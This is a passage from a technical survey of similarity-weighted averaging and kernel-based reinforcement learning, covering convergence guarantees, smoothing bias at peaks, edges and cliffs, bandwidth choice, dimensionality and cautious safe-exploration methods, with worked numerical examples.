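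Some linear methods can become stable by limiting extrapolation. In *Limiting Extrapolation in Linear Approximate Value Iteration*, Lazaric, Zanette and colleagues estimate values at a set of anchor states. If every other state's features are a weighted average of the anchors' features, with non-negative weights, errors grow linearly with the number of passes instead of exponentially. In preliminary simulations, this method worked on simple problems where ordinary least squares diverged.

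### An exact solution to a different problem

Gordon's other result is that the approximate solution for one environment is the exact solution for another. Jong and Stone (2007), in *Model-Based Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the second environment explicitly. Its only states are the exemplars. When an action would take the agent to a state $s'$, the agent jumps from there to a random exemplar, with probabilities equal to the weights in the average at $s'$:

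$$\tilde P(x'|x,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|x,a)\,\lambda_{x'}(s')$$

Suppose an action leads to state 1.5. In the new environment, the agent moves to the exemplar at 0 with probability 0.212, the one at 1 with probability 0.576, and the one at 3 with probability 0.212. The expected value of this move is the similarity-weighted average at 1.5. If the weights sum to less than one, the remaining probability is the chance that the episode ends, with a value of zero. The new environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, so it has exactly one optimal value function.

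A designer can use this to judge a similarity function. If there is a wall between 1.5 and 3, the agent in the new environment passes through it 21% of the time, and the computed values are exactly right for an agent that can do this.

### Learning from stored transitions

Gordon's method needs a model of the environment. Ormoneit and Sen (2002), in *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the model with recorded experience. The agent stores transitions, each with a start state $s_k$, an action, a reward $r_k$ and an end state $s'_k$. To evaluate action $a$ in state $s$, it looks only at transitions in which it took that action, and weights each by the similarity of its start state to $s$:

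$$\hat Q(s,a) = \sum_k \lambda^a_k(s)\,\big[r_k + \gamma \hat V(s'_k)\big], \qquad \hat V(s'_k) = \max_b \hat Q(s'_k,b)$$

Each weight $\lambda^a_k(s)$ is a similarity divided by the total similarity for that action. Suppose the agent has moved right from states 0, 1 and 3, with rewards of −1, −1 and 10. It currently values the first two end states at 5 and 8, and the third transition ended the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the targets are 3.5, 6.2 and 10, and the estimate for moving right from state 1.5 is 0.212 × 3.5 + 0.576 × 6.2 + 0.212 × 10 = 6.43.

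The formula uses $\hat V$ only at recorded end states, so the agent can run value iteration on those states until their values stop changing, then use the same formula for any new state. The recorded end states form another finite decision process, so their values converge to the same solution from any starting guess.

The method is also consistent, which means that with enough data it leads to optimal decisions. Barreto, Precup and Pineau (2016) state in *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of choosing a suboptimal action falls to zero if the number of transitions for every action grows without limit and the bandwidth shrinks at a suitable rate. The bandwidth has to shrink slowly enough for each average to include more and more transitions. With a fixed bandwidth, the solution is still unique but may be wrong.

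*Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning in Average-Cost Problems* (Ormoneit and Glynn, 2000) applied a version without discounting to investment. Each day, the agent chose how much of its wealth to hold in a stock, using recent volatility as its state. On simulated prices, it had a better risk-adjusted return than holding the stock in all seven test years with positive growth, though in some years the margin was tiny. On the German DAX index, it did better in four years out of five, but in 2000 its score was −0.008, against 0.148 for holding the index.

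The main drawback is that computation grows with the square of the number of transitions, because each pass of value iteration compares every end state with every recorded start state. With 10,000 transitions, there are about 100 million similarities.

### Generalising the effects of actions

Kernel-based reinforcement learning also assumes that an action taken from similar states leads to the same end state. If the agent once moved right from 1 to 2, the method uses this transition to predict that moving right from 1.5 will also lead to 2. Jong and Stone's algorithm, AMBI, instead applies the recorded change of +1 and predicts 2.5. Since 2.5 may not be a recorded state, AMBI uses a second average to estimate its value. Both steps are averagers, so the result is again the exact solution of a finite decision process.

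Jong and Stone tested the difference on Mountain Car, a version of the hill task, over 50 trials. With recorded end states, the agent learned much faster than one that divided the state space into a grid, but it settled on worse policies. In one run, it chose to reverse across a large region where the car was already moving forwards. The recorded reverse moves nearby had happened to start from more valuable states, so the model predicted that reversing would take the car to those states. With recorded changes, the agent still learned fast and reached near-optimal policies. On this task and a puddle task, AMBI also did better than three of the most competitive entries from a 2005 benchmarking workshop.

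Part of AMBI's advantage came from exploration. If a state's total similarity to the stored data is below a threshold, AMBI assigns it the highest possible value, which encourages the agent to explore it. In preliminary tests of kernel-based reinforcement learning with random exploration, the agent almost never found the goal of Mountain Car. AMBI still requires a lot of computation, because each new transition can require updates across the whole model. Jong and Stone's implementation stopped adding data after 10,000 transitions.

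### Compressing the data

Barreto and colleagues make the method cheaper by planning over a small number $m$ of representative states. Their algorithm, kernel-based stochastic factorisation (KBSF), relies on a property of transition matrices, whose rows are lists of probabilities. If a large transition matrix is the product $DK$ of two smaller matrices whose rows are also probabilities, then multiplying them in the opposite order gives a smaller transition matrix. For example, with three original states and two representative ones:

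$$D=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad K=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4&0\\0.2&0&0.8\end{pmatrix},\quad KD=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

$DK$ is a 3 × 3 matrix, while $KD$ is 2 × 2. In KBSF, $K$ records how similar representative states are to recorded start states, and $D$ records how similar recorded end states are to representative states. From a representative state, the agent follows a recorded transition that started somewhere similar, then moves from that transition's end state to a similar representative state.

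With 10,000 transitions and 100 representative states, the two matrices need about 2 million similarities instead of 100 million, and value iteration runs on only 100 states. The computation needed to build the model grows linearly with the number of transitions. An incremental version adds each transition to the small model and then discards it, so memory use doesn't grow with experience.

Barreto and colleagues bound the difference between KBSF's values and those of the full method, and prove that this difference can be made as small as desired by using enough representative states. They tested KBSF on tasks that included balancing poles, scheduling HIV drugs and suppressing epileptic seizures. On several of the tasks, it outperformed least-squares policy iteration and fitted Q-iteration, two standard methods for learning from fixed data. It also outperformed SARSA on a difficult task in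 which the agent learned as it acted.

### Q-Measure-Learning

Wang (2026), in *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL*, keeps all the visited state-action pairs but avoids repeated passes over them. Each visited pair $Z_k$ has two weights. One, $W_k$, carries its target and can be negative. The other, $u_k$, records that the agent visited the pair. The estimate for any pair $z$ is

$$q(z) = \frac{\sum_k W_k\,\text{sim}(z,Z_k)}{\sum_k u_k\,\text{sim}(z,Z_k)}$$

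After each step, the agent computes a Q-learning target $Y$. It multiplies the old $W$ weights by $1-\alpha$ and gives the pair it just left the weight $\alpha Y$. It updates the $u$ weights in the same way, using a step size that keeps them equal and summing to one.

Suppose the agent has left three pairs with targets of 2, 4 and 10. With a step size of $1/n$ at step $n$, their $W$ weights are 0.67, 1.33 and 3.33. The agent then receives a reward of 0.6 and estimates the value of the best next action as 6, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the new target is $0.6 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6$. The step size is now 1/4, and the weights become 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 1.5, each a quarter of its target. The ratio is then nearly the similarity-weighted average of all the targets so far. It differs only because the denominator includes the newest pair before that pair has a target, which matters less as data accumulate.

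The agent never recomputes an old target, whereas kernel-based reinforcement learning does. Early targets rest on poor estimates, and they lose influence only as new ones arrive. A step size that shrinks more slowly than $1/n$ makes them fade faster. The ratio can also fall outside the range of possible values, so Wang clips it when computing targets. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the limits are $\pm 1/(1-\gamma)$, or ±10 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

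At each step, the agent computes one similarity per visited state-action pair for each possible action. Computation per step therefore grows linearly with experience, and total computation grows with the square of the run's length.

Wang proves that the value estimates converge with probability one to the fixed point of a smoothed Bellman operator, with the largest error across all state-action pairs shrinking to zero. This operator computes the Bellman target for every pair, then replaces it with a similarity-weighted average of the targets, in which pairs that the agent visits more often count for more. By Gordon's argument, the operator shrinks the gap between any two value functions by a factor of $\gamma$. The rest of the proof shows that the noisy updates, with suitably shrinking step sizes, eventually follow a smooth path towards the fixed point. The fixed point can still differ from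 the true optimal values, by an amount that depends on the bandwidth.

The proof requires continuous rewards and dynamics, similarities that never fall to zero, and a fixed rule for choosing actions while learning. Under that rule, the influence of the agent's starting point must shrink geometrically over time. An agent that acts on its improving estimates doesn't meet the fixed-rule condition, because the way it chooses actions changes as it learns.

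In Wang's experiment, an agent managed stocks of two products, with room for 15 units of each, and chose among 99 possible orders. Demand was random, and the agent paid for ordering, storage and lost sales. It placed random orders for 30,000 steps, with $\gamma = 0.7$. Wang compared its estimates with a dynamic programming solution on a grid of 625 states. The error fell during learning but levelled off at about 0.1, where values range from about −3.3 to 0. Most of this error was a uniform overestimate, which doesn't affect which action looks best, and the learned ordering policy closely resembled the dynamic programming one.

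Results were similar for bandwidths from 0.5 to 2, but a bandwidth of 0.1 gave rougher estimates and slower learning. When Wang raised demand so that random orders could no longer fill the shelves, the agent visited only states with low stock, and its estimates for high stock were unreliable. The plots come from a single training run and include no other learning algorithm for comparison, so they illustrate the theorem but don't show that the method learns faster than others.

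### Which guarantee covers which update

None of these proofs covers the TD update of exemplar values in Foster and Jones's models, even though their estimates are similarity-weighted averages. Wiering (2004), in *Convergence and Divergence in Standard and Averaging Reinforcement Learning*, separates two update rules. The "standard" rule, which Foster and Jones use, changes each exemplar value according to the error in the combined estimate. The "averaging" rule moves each exemplar value towards the target from its own current level:

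$$\Delta v(E) = \alpha\,a(E)\,\big(\text{target} - v(E)\big)$$

For the exemplars that store 2, 4 and 10, with a target of 6 at state 1.5 and a learning rate of 0.5, the standard rule raised all three values, including the 10. The averaging rule raises the 2 and the 4 but lowers the 10 to 9.58. As long as the activations sum to one, the averaging rule can't push a value past the target, so the values can't grow without limit.

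Averaging keeps learning stable but makes the estimates less accurate. If the true values at states 0, 1 and 3 are 2, 4 and 10 and the agent visits the three states equally often, the standard rule can learn exemplar values that reproduce them exactly. The averaging rule settles near 3.40, 4.28 and 8.32, because it averages once when storing the targets and again when using them. In Wiering's maze experiments, which used overlapping tiles instead of exemplars, averaging gave better results with small discount factors and worse results with large ones.

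The standard rule can diverge even with similarity-weighted averages. Suppose the agent repeatedly updates its estimate at state 1.5 from a transition to state 1 with no reward, and never updates at state 1 itself. Each update changes the estimate at 1.5 by $0.422\alpha\delta$ and the estimate at 1 by $0.454\alpha\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target moves by $0.450\alpha\delta$, more than the estimate at 1.5 does, so the TD error grows. With a learning rate of 0.5, the error quadruples every 100 updates. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target would move less than the estimate, and the error would shrink.

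The danger arises in off-policy learning, where the agent evaluates one policy from experience produced by a different policy. An agent that follows the policy it evaluates would also continue from state 1 and correct the estimate there. Wiering cites results for SARSA, which learns about the agent's own policy. With fixed features and a fixed policy, the standard rule converges. If the policy changes, the values stay within a bounded region, and they converge if the agent keeps exploring and its policy changes gently enough as its estimates change.

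Q-learning is off-policy because it evaluates the best policy while the agent explores. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023) describes the stability of Q-learning with linear function approximation as a topic that has been open for over three decades. The paper proves that a particular optimistic exploration rule keeps the learned weights bounded, but does not settle whether they converge.

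| Learning rule | What must stay fixed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration with an averager, including kernel-based reinforcement learning | Exemplars or transitions, similarity function | One solution from any start |
| Q-Measure-Learning | Exploration policy, similarity function | Converges to one solution |
| Averaging rule | Exemplars, similarity function | Values stay bounded |
| Standard rule with SARSA | Exemplars, similarity function, policy | Converges |
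| Standard rule with SARSA and a changing policy | Exemplars, similarity function | Values stay bounded |
| Standard rule with Q-learning | Exemplars, similarity function | None in general |

Foster and Jones's 2017 model uses SARSA, which avoids the off-policy problem, but it also adds exemplars and adjusts their attention weights as it learns. Each new exemplar changes the activations of all the others. Because the attention weights are learned from TD errors, the activations depend on the values. Two learners with different exemplar values would therefore soon average with different weights, and Gordon's inequality would no longer apply. A designer could fix the exemplars and attention weights, run value iteration to convergence, then change the exemplars and weights and repeat. Each stage would have a unique solution, although the proofs don't show that the sequence of solutions would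 converge.

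## When averaging over similar states gives wrong values

A learner can converge to the wrong values. Gordon argues that an averager settles on one set of values, but that these are exactly right only for an altered environment in which the agent jumps to similar exemplars. How far they are from the real values depends on how well similarity matches value. As Foster and Jones put it, a model that generalises strongly between states with very different outcomes will make biased estimates.

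To isolate this error, suppose that every exemplar stores the true value of its state. The activations add up to one, so the error at state $S$ is

$$\tilde V(S) - V(S) = \sum_E a(E)\,\big[V(E) - V(S)\big]$$

An exemplar contributes to the error only if it has a noticeable activation and a different value from $S$. Errors from exemplars with higher values than $S$ can cancel errors from those with lower values, and the bias is the error that remains.

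### Peaks, valleys and uneven sampling

Suppose that states are points on a line and that the agent has many exemplars, with density $p(s)$ around state $s$. It uses a symmetric smoothing kernel $K$ with bandwidth $h$. If $u$ is the distance to an exemplar in bandwidths, the sum above becomes

$$\tilde V(s) - V(s) = \frac{\int K(u)\,\big[V(s+hu) - V(s)\big]\,p(s+hu)\,du}{\int K(u)\,p(s+hu)\,du}$$

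For a small bandwidth, the difference in values is roughly $hu\,V' + \tfrac12 h^2u^2\,V''$, and the density is roughly $p + hu\,p'$. Terms with a single factor of $u$ cancel, because exemplars at equal distances on either side have equal similarity. The largest remaining terms give

$$\text{bias} \approx h^2\,\mu_2\left[\frac{V''}{2} + \frac{V'\,p'}{p}\right]$$

Here $\mu_2 = \int u^2K(u)\,du$ is the kernel's variance, which is 1 for the Gaussian kernel $e^{-u^2/2}$ scaled to have area 1. *An Upper Bound of the Bias of Nadaraya–Watson Kernel Regression* (Tosatto, Akrour and Peters, 2020) traces this formula to a 1969 analysis by Rosenblatt.

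The first term depends on curvature. For example, a Gaussian kernel with $h = 0.1$ might average exemplars spread evenly over the states from 0 to 1, with true values of $10 - 40(s-0.5)^2$. These values rise from 0 at either end to a peak of 10 at $s = 0.5$. The second derivative is −80, so the bias at the peak is 0.01 × (−40) = −0.4, and the estimate is 9.6. All the other exemplars have lower values than the peak, so none can cancel the error. In a valley of the same shape, the estimate would be 0.4 too high. Averaging therefore makes the best states look less attractive than they are and the worst ones less dangerous.

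The second term depends on where the agent has been. On a slope, the average is pulled towards the values on the more densely sampled side. Suppose that $V = 10s$ and that the density of exemplars is proportional to $s$. The estimate at state 0.5 is then 5.2 instead of 5. If the density were proportional to $1-s$ instead, the estimate would be 4.8.

In reinforcement learning, the agent's own policy largely determines the density of stored exemplars. Two agents could store only correct values and still give different estimates for state 0.5 because one of them spent more time in higher-value states. If an agent starts to visit high-value states more often and stores more exemplars there, its estimates for the states leading up to them will rise, even if nothing about those states has changed.

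The formula is reliable only for narrow bandwidths. Tosatto and colleagues compared it with simulated biases and found that it often underestimated the bias near the edges of the data. It also greatly overestimated the bias for $\log\cosh(60x)/60$, a function shaped like a V with a slightly rounded tip. The function's second derivative at the tip is 60, so with $h = 0.1$ the formula predicts a bias of 0.3. The actual bias for evenly spread exemplars is about 0.07, because the curvature is confined to a region much narrower than the bandwidth.

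Tosatto and colleagues derive an upper limit on the bias that holds for any bandwidth $h$. It requires a Lipschitz constant $L$, the most the value can change per unit of distance from the state in question. For a Gaussian kernel and evenly spread exemplars in one dimension, the limit is about $0.8Lh$. If $L = 10$ and $h = 0.1$, the bias can't exceed 0.8.

### The edge of the data

The bias can reach this limit. Suppose again that $V = 10s$ and that the exemplars are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At state 0, the average is too high because there are no exemplars below 0 to balance those above it. The formula misses this bias. It predicts none anywhere, since the value has no curvature and the density has no slope.

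| State | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.29 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.06 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.20 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 9.81 |
| 2 | 20 | 9.90 |

Edge bias shrinks more slowly than interior bias. Halving the bandwidth cuts the error at the peak to a quarter, but only halves the error at state 0, from 0.80 to 0.40.

In the last two rows, we assume that values keep rising beyond the data. The estimate there approaches 10, the value of the nearest exemplar, because a Gaussian kernel falls off so steeply that this exemplar gets nearly all the weight. With the exponential similarity function from earlier sections, the estimate stops changing entirely. A narrower bandwidth doesn't help in either case.

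*Batch Reinforcement Learning with a Nonparametric Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2020) presents this flatness as an advantage. Its algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and adjusts a policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises the estimated return. Where the estimates are flat, no direction raises it, so the updates do little to move the policy away from the data. Other methods often need an explicit constraint to achieve this. But flat estimates don't assign low values to unexplored states. An agent comparing state 2 with state 0.9 would choose state 2, with an estimate of 9.90 against 8.71, even if there is a cliff at state 2.

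### Cliffs and walls

Now suppose the value is 0 below state 0.5 and 10 from there on. At state 0.45, half a bandwidth below the jump, about 31% of the weight falls on exemplars worth 10, so the estimate is 3.1 instead of 0. An agent choosing between this state and another worth 2 would wrongly pick this one.

A narrower bandwidth moves this error closer to the cliff without removing it. With $h = 0.01$, the estimate is almost 0 at 0.45 but 3.1 at 0.495. Just below the jump, it is close to 5 for any bandwidth. Narrowing the bandwidth therefore reduces the average error across all states but not the largest error. This matters most in tasks like cliffworld, where the best path runs along the edge.

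Gershman and Daw's example of a bank vault shows the same problem in physical space. A place inside the vault can be very close to one outside it but have a very different value. Whether an exemplar learner confuses the two depends on how thick the wall is relative to the kernel's bandwidth. With a Gaussian kernel, places on either side of a wall 0.1 units thick have a similarity of 0.61 if the bandwidth is 0.1, but 0.0003 if it is 0.025.

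The second pair of numbers matches an experiment in *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning: A Finite-Time Analysis* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2021). The agent explored two rooms separated by a wall, each with one rewarding region. It used kernel averages to predict rewards and next states, and added a bonus for unfamiliar states. Over 50,000 episodes it collected more reward than learners that divided the space into cells. Towards the end, though, its policy may have been slightly worse than that of a learner with cells of comparable width. Domingues and colleagues suggest that smoothing bias is the reason, since a Gaussian kernel also gives weight to exemplars more than a cell's width away.

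Long and colleagues partly attribute a more complete failure to averaging. In their task, the agent starts in the middle of a square. Reaching a corner region gives a reward of 100, and two puddles on the way each give a penalty of 10. A kernel learner without an exploration bonus scored near zero throughout. They say the kernel and the negative estimates at the puddles together kept the agent away from the goal. But the bandwidth was 0.025, and the middle of the passage between the puddles is more than five bandwidths from both, so its similarity to them is about one ten-millionth. The lack of an exploration bonus seems the more likely cause, particularly since similar learners with one succeeded.

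### Jumps in reward

Sharp changes in value between similar states often come from rewards that change abruptly. In *Consistency of Fuzzy Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Buşoniu, Ernst and colleagues (2008) tested how such jumps affect an averager that stores values at grid points and interpolates between them. They proved that it approaches the optimal values as the grid becomes finer, provided that rewards and transitions change smoothly enough.

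They then had it control a simulated motor, with the motor's position and speed as the state. One version of the task had a smooth reward that penalised distance from a target. The other added to each reward an amount that depended on whether the motor entered or left a rectangle around the target. This lowers the true value of every action inside the rectangle by 10 and leaves the values outside unchanged, which creates a cliff at the rectangle's edge without changing which action is best in any state.

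With the smooth reward, the policy was close to optimal from about ten grid points per variable upwards. With the discontinuous reward, performance varied erratically with the number of grid points, was often worse than with the smooth reward, and hadn't settled by 41 points per variable. Exact values would have led to the same choices in both tasks. But with interpolation, two actions can lead to states at different distances from the cliff, so smoothing adds different errors to their estimates.

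### Similar states that lead to different places

Smooth rewards alone don't guarantee that neighbouring states have similar values. Two balls released on either side of a ridge start close together and end up in different valleys. Buşoniu and colleagues' proof shows how much separation is acceptable. Suppose that rewards change by at most $L_r$ per unit of distance, and that one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L_f$. The immediate rewards then differ by at most $L_r$ per unit of initial distance, the next rewards by $L_rL_f$, and so on. With discounting, the values change by at most

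$$L_r\,\big[1 + \gamma L_f + (\gamma L_f)^2 + \dots\big] = \frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L_f}$$

per unit of distance, as long as $\gamma L_f$ is less than 1.

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and neighbours that stay the same distance apart, the values can be up to 20 times as steep as the rewards. If neighbours move apart by 4% per step, this limit rises to about 83 times. Beyond about 5%, the sum diverges, and the argument no longer limits how sharply values can change between neighbours. Similarity is therefore a safer guide to value in a stable system than in an unstable one, such as a pole balanced on end. It is also safer over a short time horizon, because neighbours have less time to move apart.

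### States that look identical

The most extreme mismatch occurs when states with different values have identical descriptions. Suppose two floors of a hotel look the same to a delivery robot, and its destination is on one of them. The corridor outside the lift is worth 10 on the destination floor and 0 on the other. If the robot has visited both equally often, any similarity-weighted average gives 5 for both. If 90% of its visits were to the destination floor, the estimate for both is 9.

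This problem is called aliasing. The distance between the two corridors is zero, so they have the same similarity to every exemplar at any bandwidth. More experience only makes the robot's estimate of the mixture more precise. A table or a neural network using the same description would fail in the same way. The robot needs extra information in its state, such as the button it pressed in the lift.

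Designers sometimes treat different states as identical on purpose. In the two-room task, Domingues and colleagues also tried a distance that ignores which room the agent is in, because the rooms are equivalent. The agent then learned about both rooms from each visit to either one, and its learning was considerably faster. If the reward had been in a different place in each room, the same distance would have caused the hotel problem.

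### Choosing the bandwidth

A very narrow bandwidth would avoid much of the bias at peaks, edges and cliffs if exemplar values were exact. But observed returns are noisy, and a narrow average includes few of them. Suppose that each exemplar stores one independent return with a variance of 16. With $n$ exemplars spread evenly from 0 to 1, a Gaussian kernel averages over the equivalent of about $3.5nh$ equally weighted returns, so the variance of the estimate is about $16/(3.5nh)$. At the peak in the first example, the bias is $-40h^2$. The expected squared error at the peak is then:

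| Bandwidth | Bias | Squared error, 100 exemplars | Squared error, 10,000 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.02 | 2.26 | 0.023 |
| 0.04 | −0.06 | 1.13 | 0.015 |
| 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 0.15 | −0.90 | 1.11 | 0.81 |

The best bandwidth is about 0.09 with 100 exemplars and about 0.04 with 10,000. In general, the squared bias is proportional to $h^4$ and the variance to $1/(nh)$, where $h$ is the bandwidth and $n$ is the number of exemplars. Their sum, the mean squared error, is smallest when $h$ shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/5}$. The error then falls in proportion to $n^{-4/5}$, so a hundred times as much data reduces it by a factor of about 40. If the agent keeps a bandwidth of 0.10, the same increase in data reduces the error only from 0.61 to 0.16, and further data can't bring it below the squared bias of 0.16.

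The calculation requires the curvature of the true values, which the agent doesn't know. *Batch Reinforcement Learning with a Nonparametric Off-Policy Policy Gradient* chooses the bandwidth by cross-validation, which means predicting held-out data from the rest with several bandwidths and keeping the one with the smallest error. The held-out data come from the same regions of the state space as the rest, so this test is a poor measure of accuracy in states that the agent rarely visits.

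Using one bandwidth for the whole space is also a compromise, because a wide bandwidth suits regions where values change gradually, while a narrow one is needed where they drop sharply. Domingues and colleagues suggest bandwidths that adapt to the data as a topic for further research, and Long and colleagues suggest the same five years later.

### The cost of extra dimensions

The width of the similarity function is harder to choose when states are described by more dimensions. A window of 0.1 on either side of a state covers 20% of the interval from 0 to 1. In ten dimensions, a box of the same width covers $0.2^{10}$ of the space, or about one part in ten million. An agent with a million evenly spread exemplars would usually find none in the box. The agent has to widen the similarity function to include enough exemplars, and it then averages over states that differ more in value.

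In $d$ dimensions, the variance grows as $1/(nh^d)$, while the squared bias still grows as $h^4$. With the best bandwidth, the expected squared error falls in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$. Ignoring constants, matching the accuracy of 100 exemplars in one dimension takes:

| Dimensions | Exemplars needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 250 |
| 5 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 400,000 |

A learner can need far fewer exemplars if some dimensions don't affect value. In several dimensions, the bias is a sum of one term per dimension, each with its own bandwidth, slope and curvature. A dimension along which the value never changes adds no bias, however wide its bandwidth. If only one of ten dimensions matters, a learner that averages freely over the other nine needs about 100 exemplars, as it would in one dimension. A learner with equal bandwidths in all dimensions doesn't get this reduction, as was the case for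 Jones and Cañas's fixed-similarity learner on their grid. The learner has to know which dimensions are irrelevant to benefit, which is a reason to learn the similarity function.

Theoretical guarantees for agents that explore show the same dependence on dimension. Domingues and colleagues bound the regret, or total reward lost compared with the best policy, over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound is

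$$H^2\sqrt{NK} + LHKh + H^3 N N_S$$

Here $L$ limits how steeply the optimal values can change, $N$ is the number of balls of radius $h$ needed to cover the state-action space, and $N_S$ is the number needed to cover the states alone. The middle term comes from smoothing bias, which can reduce the agent's return by up to about $Lh$ at each of $HK$ steps. A narrower bandwidth reduces this bias, but $N$ grows as $h^{-d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the state-action space, so the agent has to learn about more regions separately. With the bandwidth that Domingues and colleagues choose, the bound becomes $H^3K^{2d/(2d+1)}$.

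Long and colleagues' theorem improves this to

$$H^{1+1/(d_{SA}+2)}\,K^{(d_{SA}+d_S)/(d_{SA}+d_S+1)}$$

where $d_{SA}$ is the dimension of the state-action space and $d_S$ that of the state space. For two-dimensional states and a handful of separate actions, both dimensions are 2. The dependence on $K$ is then the same in both bounds, $K^{4/5}$. But the power of $H$ falls from 3 to 1.25, so for episodes of 100 steps that factor drops from a million to about 316. Long and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to a smaller exploration bonus where the value of the next state is predictable, and the rest to a bandwidth that depends on $H$ as well as $K$.

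In both results, learning still slows sharply as the state dimension $d$ grows. With separate actions, both bounds on the average regret per episode fall as $K^{-1/(2d+1)}$, so halving them takes 8 times as many episodes in one dimension and about two million times as many in ten. Part of this increase may come from weaknesses in the algorithms or proofs, but the best known lower bound for any learner that relies only on this kind of smoothness still implies a factor of at least 4,096 in ten dimensions.

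These worst-case figures cover tasks in which every dimension matters and values change as sharply as the assumptions allow. Domingues and colleagues point out that kernel-based learners have done well on real control problems with around ten dimensions, including the HIV and epilepsy tasks that Barreto and colleagues used. A designer who knows that a task is simpler than the worst case can build that knowledge into the similarity function.

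### Fitting a line instead of a constant

One remedy for edge bias is local linear regression. Instead of the best constant around state $s$, the agent finds the best line, by choosing $c$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_E \text{sim}(s,E)\,\big(v(E) - c - b\,(x_E - s)\big)^2$$

where $x_E$ is the position of exemplar $E$, and then uses $c$ as its estimate. In the picture of a bar held by springs, the bar can now tilt.

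On the slope $V = 10s$, this gives exactly 0 at the edge and 5 in the middle, however unevenly the exemplars are spread. More generally, the term $V'p'/p$ disappears from the bias, as *Bias Correction Estimation for Continuous-Time Asset Return Model with Jumps* (2018) shows in a model of asset returns. At an edge, the bias falls in proportion to $h^2$ instead of $h$, according to *Universal local linear kernel estimators in nonparametric regression* (2022). *Selected Topics in Statistical Computing* (2020) adds that, with plenty of data, the simpler average has no lower variance to offset its larger bias.

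That comparison applies away from the edges. At an edge, the slope of the line is hard to estimate because the data lie on one side only. With a Gaussian kernel, the local line's variance there is about three times that of the average. For $h = 0.1$ and returns with a variance of 16, the expected squared error at state 0 with 100 exemplars is 2.9 for the line and 1.5 for the average. With 1,000 exemplars, the agent can estimate the slope well enough that removing the bias reduces the error, which is 0.29 for the line and 0.73 for the average.

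Fitting a line does not remove the errors at peaks and cliffs. The estimates are still 9.6 at the peak and 3.1 just below the cliff, because the best line passes through the average when exemplars are evenly spread on both sides. Fitting a line also gives some exemplars negative weights, here those more than about 1.25 bandwidths from the edge, so the method loses the convergence guarantee of averagers.

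### Cautious estimates

An agent can also use a limit on how fast values change to work out how wrong an estimate might be. If the value at state $s'$ is at least 8 and values change by at most 10 per unit of distance, then a state 0.3 away is worth at least 5. In *A Cautious Approach to Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues (2010) use this idea to plan in deterministic environments. Their agent joins recorded transitions into a "broken" trajectory, in which each transition may start some distance from where the last one ended. It adds up the rewards and subtracts a penalty for every gap.

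The penalty per unit of distance, with $N$ steps left, is $L_r(1 + L_f + \dots + L_f^{N-1})$. Suppose that $L_r = 10$ and $L_f = 1$, and that the agent plans two steps from state 0. It has recorded one transition from 0.1 to 0.5 with a reward of 3, and another that starts at 0.45 with a reward of 5. The gap between 0 and 0.1 has a penalty of 20 × 0.1 = 2, and the gap between 0.5 and 0.45 has a penalty of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The recorded rewards add up to 8, so after subtracting the penalties, the agent is guaranteed a return of at least 5.5 if it takes the same two actions. The algorithm, CGRL, finds the sequence of actions with the highest guaranteed return.

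Fonteneau and colleagues tested CGRL on a robot that had to get past a puddle with large penalties. When the data covered the whole area, CGRL and a standard method, fitted Q-iteration with randomised decision trees, both steered it around the puddle. After the researchers removed all the transitions with large penalties, fitted Q-iteration sent the robot through the puddle, as if the unseen area were like the dry ground around it, while CGRL still steered it around. The researchers expect averagers to make the same mistake as the trees, which seems right, since an average over dry ground can only predict dry ground. Flat estimates don't protect the agent here, because data surround the gap.

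Even in this test, the guaranteed return was well below what the robot collected. If neighbours move apart by 10% per step, the penalty at the first step of a 50-step plan is about 1,160 times $L_r$ per unit of distance, so the guarantee is worthless unless the gaps are tiny. In *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau and colleagues consider computing the true worst case over all environments that fit the data. This would give a higher guarantee, but it is a non-convex optimisation problem, which standard solvers can't be relied on to solve exactly. CGRL's guarantee approaches the true return as the largest gap in the data shrinks, but the amount of data needed to fill the gaps grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

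Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, combine such limits with similarity-weighted averages. Their agent must never enter a state whose safety score is below a threshold, but has to learn the scores from noisy measurements. The kernel gives no weight to states further away than the bandwidth $h$, so every state in an average has a score within $Lh$ of the one being estimated, and the bias can't exceed $Lh$. The agent adds a margin for noise, and treats a state as safe only if the state's score must be above the threshold and the agent can get there and back through safe states.

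On Martian terrain data, this agent found nearly three times as many safe states as one based on Gaussian processes, in much less time and without a safety violation. The margin for noise shrinks with more data, but the margin $Lh$ stays the same as long as the bandwidth $h$ is fixed. With $L = 10$ and $h = 0.1$, a state whose score is less than 1 above the threshold can't qualify as safe from its own average, however often the agent measures it. The method also needs known transitions and a correct value of $L$. If the terrain has a cliff, no finite $L$ is large enough and the safety guarantee doesn't hold.

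Domingues and colleagues use the same inequality in the opposite direction, to find the highest value that each state could have, given its neighbours. The agent then visits states that could have high values to find out whether they do. This upper limit suits a simulator, where mistakes do little harm, but a planetary rover needs the lower limit.

### Correcting the exemplar values

Both approaches leave the stored values unchanged. The agent can also adjust them until the averages match their targets, as the standard TD rule does when it converges. This removes the bias at the exemplars themselves, including those at the edge.

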